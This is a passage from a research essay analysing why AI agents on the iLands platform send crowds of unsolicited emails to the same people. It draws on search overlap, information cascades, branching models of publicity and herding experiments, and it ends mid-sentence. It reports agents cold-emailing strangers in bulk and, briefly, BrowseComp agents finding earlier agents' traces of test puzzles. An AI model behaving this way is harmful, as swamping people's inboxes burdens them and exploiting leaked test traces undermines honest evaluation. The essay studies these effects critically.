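Search results can outweigh what a model learned in training, as a mistake in Żatuchin's data shows. When asked about businesses in Warsaw, Dublin and Amsterdam, the models cited some pages about American towns with the same names. Nearly 5% of the citations for Warsaw led to businesses in Warsaw, Indiana. For Vilnius and Tallinn, which have no American namesake, the figure was under 0.2%. Of the 119 answers about Ireland that seemed to name a professional, 23 named only American people or businesses.

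A model seems unlikely to recommend an Ohio car dealer to someone in Ireland unless a page in its search results named the dealer. Separate agents that receive the same page can make the same odd choice, however different their models are.

A personal website may make someone easier to choose. In Żatuchin's data, answers that named a person drew 3.5% of their citations from individual professionals' own sites, compared with 0.9% for answers that didn't. This is only an association, and the data are about estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers. But academics and newsletter writers usually have such a site, often with an email address.

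Without shared search results, agents would rely more on memory, and a different set of people would get the emails. Jay, the DB Pro founder, would have been safe because no model could have learned about a comment he had just posted, but Rob Pike would still be at risk because models have learned from years of text about him. The most emails any one person gets would fall only if search and memory ranked different people first. If half the agents in the example searched and half relied on memory, those two people would get about 17 emails a day each. If the same person ranked first in both, that person would still get 33.

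Search engines could also show different agents different results. A completely random order would bring everyone back to one email a week but make the search engine useless. Shuffling only the names that fit a request about equally well would harm the results much less and would probably remove a good part of the crowding.

### Similar instructions

An agent told to find an estate agent in Warsaw and one told to find a philosopher of mind will not write to the same person, even if they share a model and a search engine. But agents often start from nearly identical goals. Many are told to earn some money, and others are told to be kind or to do whatever interests them.

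Some of the apparent similarity between models may come from giving them the same task. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a widely discussed claim that language models give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended questions. The original researchers had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which were bound to differ more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that much of the uniformity came from the shared prompt, although some remained after they accounted for it.

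This suggests that varied instructions could help a good deal. Suppose the 270 agents in the example had goals in ten different fields, with 27 agents and 200 possible recipients in each. Even if the agents in each field still followed a shared 1/rank list, the first-ranked person in each would get about 4.6 emails a day instead of 33, with the total number of emails unchanged.

For agents to choose different people, their instructions would have to differ in substance, not only in wording. An agent could easily read both "Earn $20" and "become financially independent" as a reason to offer its services to a journalist. The overlap in AI Village suggests that telling agents to spread out is not enough either.

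### The same incentive

The iLands agents' token budgets also gave them a reason to write. An incentive like this makes more agents write to strangers and points them towards people who might pay, reply or give them publicity.

If iLands had given its agents unlimited tokens, the first effect would presumably have shrunk. In the example, with a tenth as many senders, the first-ranked person would get 3.3 emails a day, still ten times as many as the tenth-ranked person. The second effect may be weak, since the agent that wrote to Shevlin in February picked the same kind of person without asking for money. Removing the incentive might therefore reduce the number of emails without much changing who receives them.

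The fortieth email to Sebo in a week surely had a worse chance of a reply than the first. An agent that could tell how many he had already received would do better to try somebody further down the list. If all the agents could tell, they would spread out just to improve their own chances. But an agent can't see Sebo's inbox. It can tell only that he looks like a good prospect, and sending another email takes very little effort.

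### Rejected by everyone, contacted by everyone

Economists and computer scientists were studying a related problem, algorithmic monoculture, before AI agents sent email. The usual example is hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Neither firm knows how good the candidates really are. Each can rank them with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

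If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to choose must take the algorithm's second choice, and both firms are exposed to the same errors in the ranking. A firm with its own evaluator would have an independent opinion, which can be worth more than a somewhat more accurate opinion that its rival has already used.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can leave both firms worse off. Their result needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm choosing second must do better when the firm before it ranked the candidates less accurately. When both conditions hold, there is some algorithm, more accurate than the human evaluators, that each firm does better to adopt whatever the other does. Yet the two firms would hire better people if neither adopted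 it.

The proof uses an algorithm that is only just accurate enough to be worth adopting. A firm whose rival already uses it gains almost nothing by switching too. But the rival's switch has done the firm real harm, because a more accurate rival is more likely to take the best candidate first.

Agents choosing whom to email are in a similar position, since a choice that is sensible for each can be poor for all of them together. One big difference is that a candidate who takes a job leaves the pool, which forces the second firm to choose somebody else. Sebo stays in the pool after the first email, so every other agent can choose him too.

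Kleinberg and Raghavan's model also leaves out the burden on the person being chosen. It adds up the value that firms get from their hires, but doesn't count the time candidates spend reading messages from employers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms share advice, and concludes that the danger to overall welfare does not seem grave. That may well be right for hiring, but the calculation also leaves out the burden on a person whose inbox fills up.

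*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines a systemic failure as one person being failed by every decision-maker, as when every employer rejects the same applicant. Its measure divides the share of people to whom this happens by the share expected if the decisions were independent. If three employers each reject half the applicants, independent decisions would leave 12.5% rejected by all three. If 25% are rejected by all three, the measure is 2.

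They then tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. In experiments with census and credit data, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate examples from the same source. The two sets of models were about equally accurate, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Sharing a large pre-trained model gave mixed results. In a test on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a common base.

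Convergence has to be measured differently from rejection by every employer, because each email a person receives adds to the ones he already has. A rejected applicant needs only one employer to disagree with the rest, while Sebo would need nearly all the agents to choose somebody else. Counting only the people whom every agent contacts would miss him, since the great majority of iLands agents may never have written to him.

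Exclusion and convergence can still have the same cause. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used language models to rank real CVs, with each employer interviewing the top quarter. Even when 20 employers each picked a model at random, about a fifth of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But the employers held the same number of interviews either way, five per applicant on average, so the interviews those people missed went to other applicants.

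When the researchers let employers make offers and applicants choose among them, the applicants who got jobs were happiest with their employers if all the employers used the same model. The applicants it ranked highest had many offers and could take the best one. Someone who receives 30 pitches for $20 research briefs can also pick the best, but most of the pitches are worth less than the time it takes to read them.

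### Would different personas spread the choices out?

One objection is that the agents on iLands should choose different people, because they have separate owners, memories and characters.

To some extent they do. The agent selling descriptions of Street View, for example, wrote to a newsletter writer in Portland and not to Sebo. Experiments also support the objection. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) found that more varied sets of personas were associated with more varied responses to creative tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more diverse. But the personas in the first study came from a procedure designed to make them varied. Owners on iLands invent their characters one at a time, and nobody checks whether many other owners have had the same idea.

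Adding detail to a character may even reduce diversity. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that more complex persona descriptions made models' behaviour 23% to 59% less diverse, depending on the model. Models trained to follow instructions, which most agents use, lost more diversity than the versions without that training. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found a similar collapse in populations of simulated people, and extra persona training did not undo it. Neither experiment involved choosing a person to contact, so the results cast doubt on the objection but do not refute it.

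The closest test so far is *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), which sent 43 models more than 900,000 requests to recommend scholars. Each prompt was in one of three languages and told the model to act as a doctoral student looking for a supervisor or a recruiter looking for staff, in one of five countries. The role and the language made almost no difference to the accuracy of the recommendations or to the variety and prominence of the scholars recommended. The country did matter, especially for variety.

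This suggests that giving an agent a new job title won't lead it to new people. However, the study compared the general make-up of the lists, and two lists can be equally varied without sharing any names. It also tested only two roles, both academic, and a non-academic role such as the dragon healer on iLands might have had more effect.

Separate memories can only help agents avoid repeating themselves. An agent that remembers writing to Sebo last week can avoid writing to him again, but it can't remember the emails that other agents sent, so each agent may still send him a first email. Separate owners help only if they give their agents different things to do, and many seem to have left that choice to the agents.

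Even very effective personas might not be enough. If they divided the 27,000 agents evenly among 100 interests, each interest would still have 270 agents, and some interests, such as the moral status of AI, have only a few dozen well-known people to write to. Filling Sebo's inbox as agents did in September would have taken at most about 40 of those 270.

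## Theory: how publicity draws more agents

A shared model or search ranking could lead many agents to email the same philosopher even if none of them learned what happened to another agent's email. Feedback requires someone to make an earlier contact visible. Suppose a stranger receives an email from an agent and posts it online, where a search engine indexes it. Or the stranger pays for the agent's work, and the platform advertises the sale. Another agent searching for people interested in AI agents then finds the page, concludes that this person replies to agents, and sends its own email.

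The chain can break at any step. Most people probably delete a strange email and tell nobody. A later agent may never search, or may read the post as a complaint and leave the person alone. But even an angry post is useful to a sender, because it confirms that the address works and that somebody reads the email sent there.

### How far one post can spread

The branching models that epidemiologists use to work out whether an infection will spread also apply here. Let *q* be the share of contacts that somebody makes public, and *m* the average number of further contacts that each public one draws. Each contact then leads to an average of *R* = *qm* more, and *R* is called the reproduction number. If *R* is below 1, a first contact and all the contacts that follow from it total 1/(1 − *R*) on average.

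If recipients publicise one email in 50 and each post draws 30 more (both numbers are invented), *R* is 0.6 and each first contact results in an average of 2.5 emails, including the first. This average is misleading, because 98 first contacts in 100 lead to no further emails, while the other two result in about 76 emails each, again including the first.

When *R* is close to 1, a small change in *q* changes the total a lot. If recipients publicise one email in 33, each first contact leads to 11 emails on average. If they publicise one in 20, *R* is 1.5, and each round of emails is on average 50% larger than the last until something stops the growth. Most chains still die out at once, since 19 emails in 20 never become public. A single first contact has only about a 3% chance of starting a chain that keeps growing, but 40 separate first contacts have about a 70% chance of starting at least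 one.

Several things could stop the chain. For example, recipients will probably post less often as emails from AI agents lose their novelty and become a nuisance. If *q* fell from one in 20 to one in 40, *R* would drop to 0.75 and the chain would fade. Growth in the number of agents has the opposite effect. If *m* is proportional to the number of agents that might see a post, the near-tripling of iLands by October would raise *R* from 0.6 to about 1.7, even if no person or agent behaved differently.

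The new emails may not all go to the person who posted. A post by Henry Shevlin might lead agents to email Shevlin, or it might only give them the idea of writing to philosophers of AI, in which case some will write to Sebo. If a third of the 30 emails go to whoever posted, and *q* is one in 20, a recipient's own posts would only double his mail, while the total across all recipients would keep growing.

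Nobody has measured *q* or *m*. Ernie Smith wrote one article about a dozen or so emails, and Sebo posted one thread about 30, which would put *q* somewhere between one in 12 and one in 30. But we know about these two cases only because both men published. Counting recipients who kept quiet would lower the estimate, perhaps by a lot.

### Copying the first few

One assumption of the model is that a visible reply attracts other agents. Economists have a well-known explanation of why such copying can be sensible for each chooser and still go wrong. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch imagined people choosing in turn between two options. Each person has a private hint about which is better and can see what earlier people chose, but not their hints.

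Suppose each hint is right 70% of the time. The first person follows their own hint. The second does the same if their hint matches the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin, because the two hints cancel out. If the first two choose the same option, the third should choose it too, even if their own hint points the other way. That hint cancels the first person's, but the second person's choice is still some evidence for the option. Everyone afterwards is in the same position, so they all copy and their hints never influence anyone, which is called an information cascade.

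The first two people both choose the better option 59.5% of the time and both choose the worse one 19.5% of the time. In the other 21% of cases they split, and the third person is in the same position as the first. About 25% of cascades (19.5 out of 79) therefore settle on the wrong option. Someone relying on a single hint would be wrong 30% of the time, so a crowd of any size does barely better than one person. A majority vote of 41 hints would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

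Banerjee reached a similar result the same year in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. In his example, 100 diners are choosing between two restaurants, A and B, and at first they all very slightly favour A. Ninety-nine of them get a hint that B is better, but the one whose hint favours A chooses first. The second diner's hint cancels the first's, which leaves only the slight initial preference, so the second also chooses A, and eventually all the others do too.

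Agents looking for somebody to write to are in a somewhat similar position. They have little evidence about who will reply, so one visible reply can outweigh everything else they know. As a result, the person who happened to answer first can attract more agents than somebody who would have been more interested.

The agents' problem is worse than that of Banerjee's diners, because the diners see every earlier choice while agents see mostly the contacts that led to something. Suppose a philosopher has answered one email out of 40 and posted about that one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a rate from a few cases, adds one success and one failure to the observed counts. Using this rule, an agent that sees only the post would estimate the chance of a reply at two in three. If it also saw the 39 unanswered emails, it would estimate less than 5%.

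In these models, a restaurant is also just as good however many people choose it, but a person who gladly answers the first agent that contacts him may ignore the thirtieth. An inference about him that was correct in August can therefore be wrong by October.

Cascades are also easy to break, as Bikhchandani and colleagues stress. A cascade of thousands of people can depend on two choices, so a little new public information can overturn it. A philosopher who posted "I do not reply to AI agents" might therefore stop many emails, provided agents found the notice and believed it. The agent Yun reported skipping an outlet because of its policy on AI writing, which suggests that some agents would heed such a notice.

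### Why a full inbox does not turn agents away

Crowding often corrects itself. In a congestion game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal described in 1973, each player picks a resource, such as a road, and the benefit of using it depends on how many others pick it. If players keep switching, one at a time, to options that suit them better, they eventually reach an arrangement in which no player would gain by switching alone.

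Suppose 30 agents can each write to one of two customers. One customer will pay $40 for a single piece of work, the other will pay $20, and each customer picks a sender at random. If all 30 agents write to the first customer, each can expect $1.33, and any one of them could get $20 by switching to the second. Agents would keep switching until 20 were writing to the first customer and ten to the second, with each expecting $2. If the agents can't see how many others are writing, they may all stay with the $40 customer, and nobody earns the $20.

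The players don't even need to know what the others are about to do. In his El Farol problem (1994), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagined 100 people deciding each week whether to go to a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't confer, but they know the attendance in past weeks, and each uses whichever of several rules of thumb has recently predicted attendance best. In Arthur's simulations, attendance settled to an average of about 60, but different people went each week. If everyone used the same rule, its forecasts would be wrong, because everyone would go whenever it predicted a quiet night.

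Attendance at Arthur's bar corrects itself because the numbers are public and the people who misjudge them spend the evening in a crowd. With an inbox, a later agent can find the one reply Shevlin posted but not the messages he left unanswered, and it loses only a few tokens if it guesses wrong.

Publishing the numbers might not fully solve the problem. If Sebo's website displayed a running count of his emails from agents, similar agents might all move on to the next philosopher at once.

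An agent learns something from getting no reply, but it can't tell whether the recipient was uninterested or had a full inbox, and it may try someone else. On 1 October, Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, heard from Clips, an iLands agent that had existed for four days. Clips had written an essay for an AI philosophy competition whose rules required a human custodian to supply a name and email address. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the agent had asked "a researcher, a professor, a few strangers" to be its custodian and had heard nothing. The lack of replies led it to email Weinberg, though it offered him the story rather than asking him to be its custodian.

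New agents also start without the experience of agents that had already tried Sebo, and by late October most iLands agents were probably newer than the September complaints.

### Traces left by earlier agents

Animals can coordinate without communicating by responding to changes that others have made to their surroundings. Biologists call this stigmergy. An ant that finds food leaves a scent trail on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it, and soon a column of ants is heading for the same spot, though no ant directed the others there.

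Something similar has happened among AI agents by accident. In 2026 Anthropic reported on agents taking BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Some commercial websites automatically turn a visitor's search into a permanent public page. Agents typed parts of the test's puzzles into these sites, search engines indexed the resulting pages, and later agents working on the same puzzles found them. One of these later agents correctly inferred that other agents had been there before it.

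If this is a general pattern, agents could converge more and more as they use the web. Agents with the same goal tend to phrase their searches alike, so their traces will collect in the same few places, where the next agent with that goal is likely to look. An ant trail to an exhausted food source fades once the ants stop renewing it, but a web page can stay up for years. In November 2026 the Financial Times was still telling the story of the email Shevlin received in February, which *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* (Faisal, 2026) recounts. An agent that finds that story will learn that Shevlin replied, but not how many agents he has ignored since.

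The BrowseComp case shows that agents leave traces that other agents find. It is much weaker evidence that the traces change where agents go. The pages held fragments of earlier agents' guesses, which are of limited use, and there is no comparison of agents that found the pages with agents that did not. An agent that realises others have already searched somewhere might look elsewhere instead. All the agents were working on the same questions, so they would have searched in similar places anyway.

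For agents that send email, the traces would include recipients' posts, news articles, and whatever agents publish about their own results. iLands counted about 3.3 million posts and shared updates by its agents up to 23 October, with some overlap between the two. If even a few of them name people who replied, the platform has an informal directory of promising recipients that nobody set out to compile. The company could check this with a text search, but it has published nothing on the question.

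### What followed the posts by Ord and Shevlin

Only Fast Company states outright that publicity brought a recipient more agents. It reported that other agents wrote to Shevlin after seeing his post about the February email. The report doesn't say how many, and it presumably relies on what the agents told him, since nobody has published their logs. The only evidence for other contacts is their dates, which can show that publicity came first but not that it caused them.

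In its entry for the agent Zack Addy, iLands uses a dash to link Toby Ord's sharing of Zack's letter to Zack's first verified dollar earnings, as if one had led to the other, but gives no date, amount or payer. The money could have come from Ord, from somebody who saw his post, or from a customer who had never heard of Ord. An agent reading the entry might still conclude that writing to an Oxford philosopher led to income.

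On 2 September Ord got another email, from a sender called Sam Ellis who claimed to be an AI agent and a journalist. Ellis wanted to ask him about agents that contact researchers for help or funding. If Ord had already shared Zack's letter, this is probably the clearest example of one contact leading to another, because the second email was about emails like the first. But Ellis could have learned about them some other way. The email also mentioned a human operator who reviewed publication decisions, and that person may have suggested Ord. Kgomo, who reproduces part of the email from a screenshot, warns that it doesn't establish who the sender was.

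The dates are more precise for Shevlin, because X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID, which appears in the link. He posted Pip's letter at 15:07 UTC on 9 September, shortly after 11 a.m. in New York. Sebo noticed his first emails that same day. Any that arrived before Shevlin's post cannot have been a response to it, so the time stamps in Sebo's inbox could rule out the post as the trigger.

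The wider coverage came too late to explain Sebo's 40 emails. iLands links to posts by Polymarket, a betting site, and Unusual Whales, a financial news account, as evidence of the public debate about Pip. The posts date from 16 and 17 September, after Sebo had given his count to 404 Media. The paid commission that iLands says followed Shevlin's reply is undated.

Sebo's own post allows a rough test. He had received at least 30 emails when he posted it on the morning of 13 September, and about 40 two days later. The rate was roughly seven a day before the post and five a day after it. Both counts are approximate, two days is a short time, and the unsubscribe option that iLands added around then may have reduced the later figure. Still, if the post had quickly drawn 30 more emails to his inbox, the rate should have jumped.

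Of the philosophers, Sebo has reported the most emails. If agents mainly wrote to people who had answered other agents, Shevlin and Ord should have received more than he did. They may have, since neither has published a total. But there is no record of Sebo publicising or answering an agent's email before that week, so his subject and prominence explain his case more easily than feedback does. Publicity about Shevlin could also have drawn agents to Sebo, but it would have had to do so within hours.

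The reasons that agents gave support the same conclusion, though only weakly. In the emails to Ord, Shevlin and Cameron Berg that Tom's Guide quotes, the agents mention the recipient's own work, and none mentions an earlier reply to another agent. But an agent that had found Shevlin through his post would still have good reason to open with his paper, because telling him that he answers such emails would be a poor way to begin.

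Feedback can't have started the emails. Futurism's dozen or so emails came over six weeks, most of them before the coverage began, and an iLands agent wrote to Kgomo on 8 September, the day before Shevlin's post. Publicity could at most have added to the emails that the agents' goals and token budgets were already producing.

### Agents that pitch stories about agents

There is better evidence that at least one agent read the coverage and used it as material. On 12 October an iLands agent called Favour published *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026) on the programming site dev.to. Favour was writing about Smith's Tedium article on agents' emails, and pointed out that Smith had given three different counts of his emails. Favour had also read the founder's reply on X.

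Favour criticised the other agents for emailing strangers who had never asked, and argued that it wrote where people "came looking". It then invited readers to send it claims to check and gave its email address. As far as anyone can tell, it did not use the article as a list of people to contact. iLands describes another agent, a songwriter called Rob, that chose a public storefront over cold emails. These are the agent's and the company's own accounts, but they fit the idea that bad publicity leads some agents to use other channels instead of cold email.

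Clips told Weinberg that it had found the competition in a more ordinary way, by looking for a venue where an AI could do philosophy and coming across the announcement on the organiser's website. It added that other agents on iLands had run into the same rule. If that is true, a public call for entries drew several agents to one competition, and none of them needed to have seen another succeed. Weinberg wondered whether somebody was playing a joke on him. He still sent Clips several questions and published the answers, so an agent that searches for philosophy editors can now find one who replied.

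By December, agents had become the main subject of pitches to Jason Koebler of 404 Media. Koebler (2026) reports in *Viral AI Agents Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are* that he was still getting several emails a day, almost all about how little the agents had earned. One email offered, for $600, the story of an agent that had worked a news beat for 78 days and made nothing. Another gave a count of 24 agent storefronts without a single sale.

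These emails reverse the El Farol problem, in which people stay away from a bar when they expect it to be crowded. The agents had learned that the market was overcrowded, and some had even counted the empty shops. Instead of leaving, they pitched the overcrowding as a story to a journalist who was already getting too many pitches.

Feedback from publicity could explain the change of subject. Articles about struggling agents had attracted a lot of readers, and an agent that searched for what journalists publish about AI agents would have found them. But about half of the offers that Koebler listed in September were already about agents, including one headed "Tip from inside iLands". An agent that has sold nothing in weeks also has little else to write about, and its own accounts are one of the few things it can report on first-hand. The mail Koebler kept receiving is no better evidence of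 feedback, because he had deliberately not opted out and the platform had grown a great deal since September.

Publicity did change what the agents could do in one respect, though not in the way the branching model assumes. After Koebler approached iLands for the December article, its founder, Kaixin Tang, went through the platform's dealings with him and brought back online some users' agents that had run out of money. A spokesperson talked to agents that had emailed Koebler, to let them "describe their own experiences". While working on the article, Koebler received a series of odd emails from agents and from the company's executives. If the revived agents were among the senders, Koebler's questions had led to more emails to him, but because Tang had intervened, not because the agents had found him through a search.

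## Controlled experiments: when language-model agents herd

The agents that wrote to Sebo may have shared a model, a page of search results or a rumour about who replies, and we can't tell which from their emails. In an experiment, researchers can control what each agent sees and change one thing at a time. So far they have had agents buy staplers, recommend songs, trade cryptocurrency and play word games. Each experiment therefore tests only one step in the process that leads many agents to write to the same person.

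### Picking from a page of results

After an agent searches for somebody to write to, it must pick from a list of candidates. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, isolated this kind of choice with a mock online shop. Each agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, with prices, ratings and review counts, and had to buy one that would suit a typical person. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eight kinds of product, including toothpaste and washing machines.

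The choices were concentrated even though the researchers shuffled the products between trials. Claude bought one fitness watch 45% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from an even spread. The other two models bought it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands were never bought. Part of this concentration comes from agents choosing well, since a good watch at a good price should get more than an eighth of the sales.

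To separate position from quality, the researchers created 500 further scenarios for each kind of product, in which they also varied prices, ratings and badges at random. They estimated how often each model would choose a product in each position if all eight were identical. Claude would choose the product at the bottom right 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often if it were second or third in the top row. The published estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would most often choose the product in the top left corner, 37% of the time. Gemini would most often choose the third product in the top row, about 20% of the time.

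Shuffling kept these preferences from benefiting any one product, but a search engine may well show many agents the same order. Suppose 1,000 agents running GPT-4.1 each saw the same eight equally suitable philosophers in the same order, and chose among them as they did among products. About 370 would write to the philosopher at the top left. If the 1,000 agents were split evenly among the three models, that philosopher would get about 210 emails, still well above the 125 each would get if the emails were spread evenly. Mixing models reduces the concentration because their favourite columns differ, but doesn't eliminate it because all three favour the top row.

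Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The effect also persisted when the shop sent a ranked text list instead of a picture, which is closer to what many agents get from a search tool. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a new model release could change who gets the emails even if no web page changes.

An "Overall Pick" badge also raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. The researchers assigned both at random, so the products' quality can't explain the changes. When agents choose people, the nearest thing to an endorsement may be iLands' page about the email that got a reply from Shevlin, though that is a much weaker cue than a badge beside a price.

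*CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in online shops whose interests conflict with the buyer's. It keeps the buyer's request fixed, varies the site's incentives, and checks whether the agent still buys the best product in the full catalogue for that buyer. It exposes failures such as ending the search too early. An agent that stopped early when searching for people would favour whoever came up first.

### Writing to businesses and taking the first offer

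*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where agents have to exchange messages before they can buy anything. Up to 100 customer agents had to find a Mexican restaurant or a contractor among up to 300 businesses, also run by agents. A customer agent searched, wrote to the businesses it chose, and waited for proposals.

The first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, the model most willing to consider later offers, chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13%. The researchers estimated the overall advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, far larger than the effect of any other factor they measured.

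This bias applies after the first contact. If agents treat people the same way, a researcher who answers politely within an hour will get most of the follow-up messages, while a slower colleague will get none.

A business's place in the search results mattered much less. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. By contrast, GPT-4.1 and the same Gemini model had clear favourites in the mock shop. But agents in the marketplace could write to all three businesses and accept the first offer, so the order of the replies may have hidden any effect of the order of the list. The mock shop is the better guide to how an agent picks one stranger to email, because that agent chooses before getting any replies.

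The marketplace also comes closest to measuring whom agents contact. Most models wrote to only a small fraction of the businesses they found, even when the search returned 100, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them. Customers also got less value from their purchases when the search returned 100 results instead of three. The value fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

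However, Bansal and colleagues counted how many businesses each agent contacted, not how often different agents contacted the same one. Their set-up also made overlap less likely. They gave the customers different orders, so that an offer tailored to one would not satisfy another, and generated a separate set of candidate businesses for each customer. The agents on iLands, by contrast, mostly shared the goal of finding someone to pay them.

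### Reading the same documents

Both of those studies varied what was on the list. Song's paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, varied the share of documents that agents had in common. Each agent retrieved its documents before trading cryptocurrency in a replay of minute-by-minute market data. The agents couldn't communicate, and all had the same prices and the same cautious limits on risk.

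The average correlation between two agents' trades was 0.04 when they had no documents in common. It rose steadily with the overlap and reached 0.41 when all their documents were the same. By the usual correction for correlated answers, 40 traders count as about 16 independent ones at the lower correlation and two or three at the higher. Agents with more documents in common did not systematically earn more.

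Song calls this herding, but no agent could see what another had done. Seeing the same documents made the agents act more alike, and the effect was large even though they were already watching identical prices. This is the most direct evidence so far that a common set of search results can by itself make separate agents act alike.

The direction of the effect probably carries over to email, but the figure of 0.41 doesn't, because a trader has only a few possible actions while a sender has thousands of possible recipients.

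### The music market

To test feedback, researchers have to let agents see what earlier agents chose. The standard design comes from an experiment on people that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest each entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

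Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. If a song became a hit in one world and a failure in another, its quality couldn't explain the difference. Showing the download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, especially in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 168,480 agents on 13 models. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics, and recommended any it liked. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. Another 11,520 were divided among 16 worlds with visible counts, and half of these worlds also listed the songs by popularity.

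The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of recommendations and close to 1 if a single song gets them all. The table separates reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, from the others.

| Who chose | Inequality with no counts shown | Increase when counts were shown | Increase when the list was also in order of popularity |
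|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Eight other models | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Before any agent could see another's choices, the agents' recommendations were already more concentrated than people's downloads. That concentration must come from a shared cause, most obviously the model, since every agent in a population ran on the same one. The agents had varied ages, countries and tastes, but their choices were still less spread out than real people's.

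The reasoning models made the most concentrated choices at the start and then copied the least. They also scored much higher on average on a general index of ability. If the same holds for email, more capable models will be less likely to write to people because they replied last week, but more likely to think of the same person unprompted. Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes is consistent with the second prediction. With only five models against eight, some of the difference could be luck.

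Copying also gave the first agents to choose a lot of influence over which songs became popular. Hashemi and colleagues compared the songs' later popularity with the choices of the first 30 agents in the same world, and with the choices of agents who saw no counts, which reflect the songs' own appeal. In the worlds where songs were ordered by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better for all 13 models. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, those early choices had a correlation of 0.998 with later popularity, compared with 0.118 for the songs' own appeal. For GPT-5 the two figures were 0.889 and 0.815, so later popularity closely matched both the early choices and the songs' own appeal.

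How the site presented the songs affected people much more than it affected agents. When the site showed the counts without ordering the list, people's later downloads followed the songs' own appeal (0.740) more closely than the first 30 visitors' choices (0.316). In the same condition, for 12 of the 13 models, later agents' downloads still followed the early agents' choices more closely than the songs' own appeal.

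Early mistakes also tended to shrink in the human markets. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the second half of the downloads matched the songs' appeal better than the first half did. Among the agents, the average change was about zero in the worlds ordered by popularity, although a longer run might have corrected the mistakes.

The comparison with people is rough because the people heard music and the agents read lyrics. Agents that send email also see no running count, so the worlds without the ordered list are closer to their situation, though even those worlds show every earlier success.

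### Following a peer or a majority

Agents may also learn of a single earlier choice, such as one post saying that a researcher replied. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) tested how much one peer's opinion influences an agent. The agent answered a multiple-choice question, saw a peer's answer, and could then change its own. The questions came from six standard sets, three on facts and three on opinions or social situations.

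The researchers chose the peer's answer based on how the agent had ranked the options. When the peer gave the agent's second choice, the agent switched to a different answer 48% of the time, compared with 29% when the peer gave the option the agent had ranked least likely. Agents switched most when they were initially unsure. When the peer gave their second choice, they switched 61% and 69% of the time on two sets of opinion questions, but only 9% of the time on a set of easier science questions.

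In further tests with several peers, the agents switched more often when the peers gave reasons and when the disagreeing answers came first. The researchers raised the rate to 63% by combining the features that made peers most persuasive. Instructions that told agents how much to follow their peers had very little effect.

Choosing whom to email is more like an opinion question than a science question. There is no right answer, and several people may seem about equally good. If an agent can't decide between two philosophers, a single sign that other agents prefer the first might be enough for it to choose that one.

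In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave agents no reason to prefer one opinion over another except how many others held it. Each of 50 agents started with one of two arbitrary opinions. They took turns in random order, about ten turns each. On each turn, an agent saw a list of all the others' current opinions and chose again. Nobody told the agents to agree. In 20 runs per model, groups of Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agents always reached complete agreement, while groups of Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did.

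For nearly every model, the chance *P* that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

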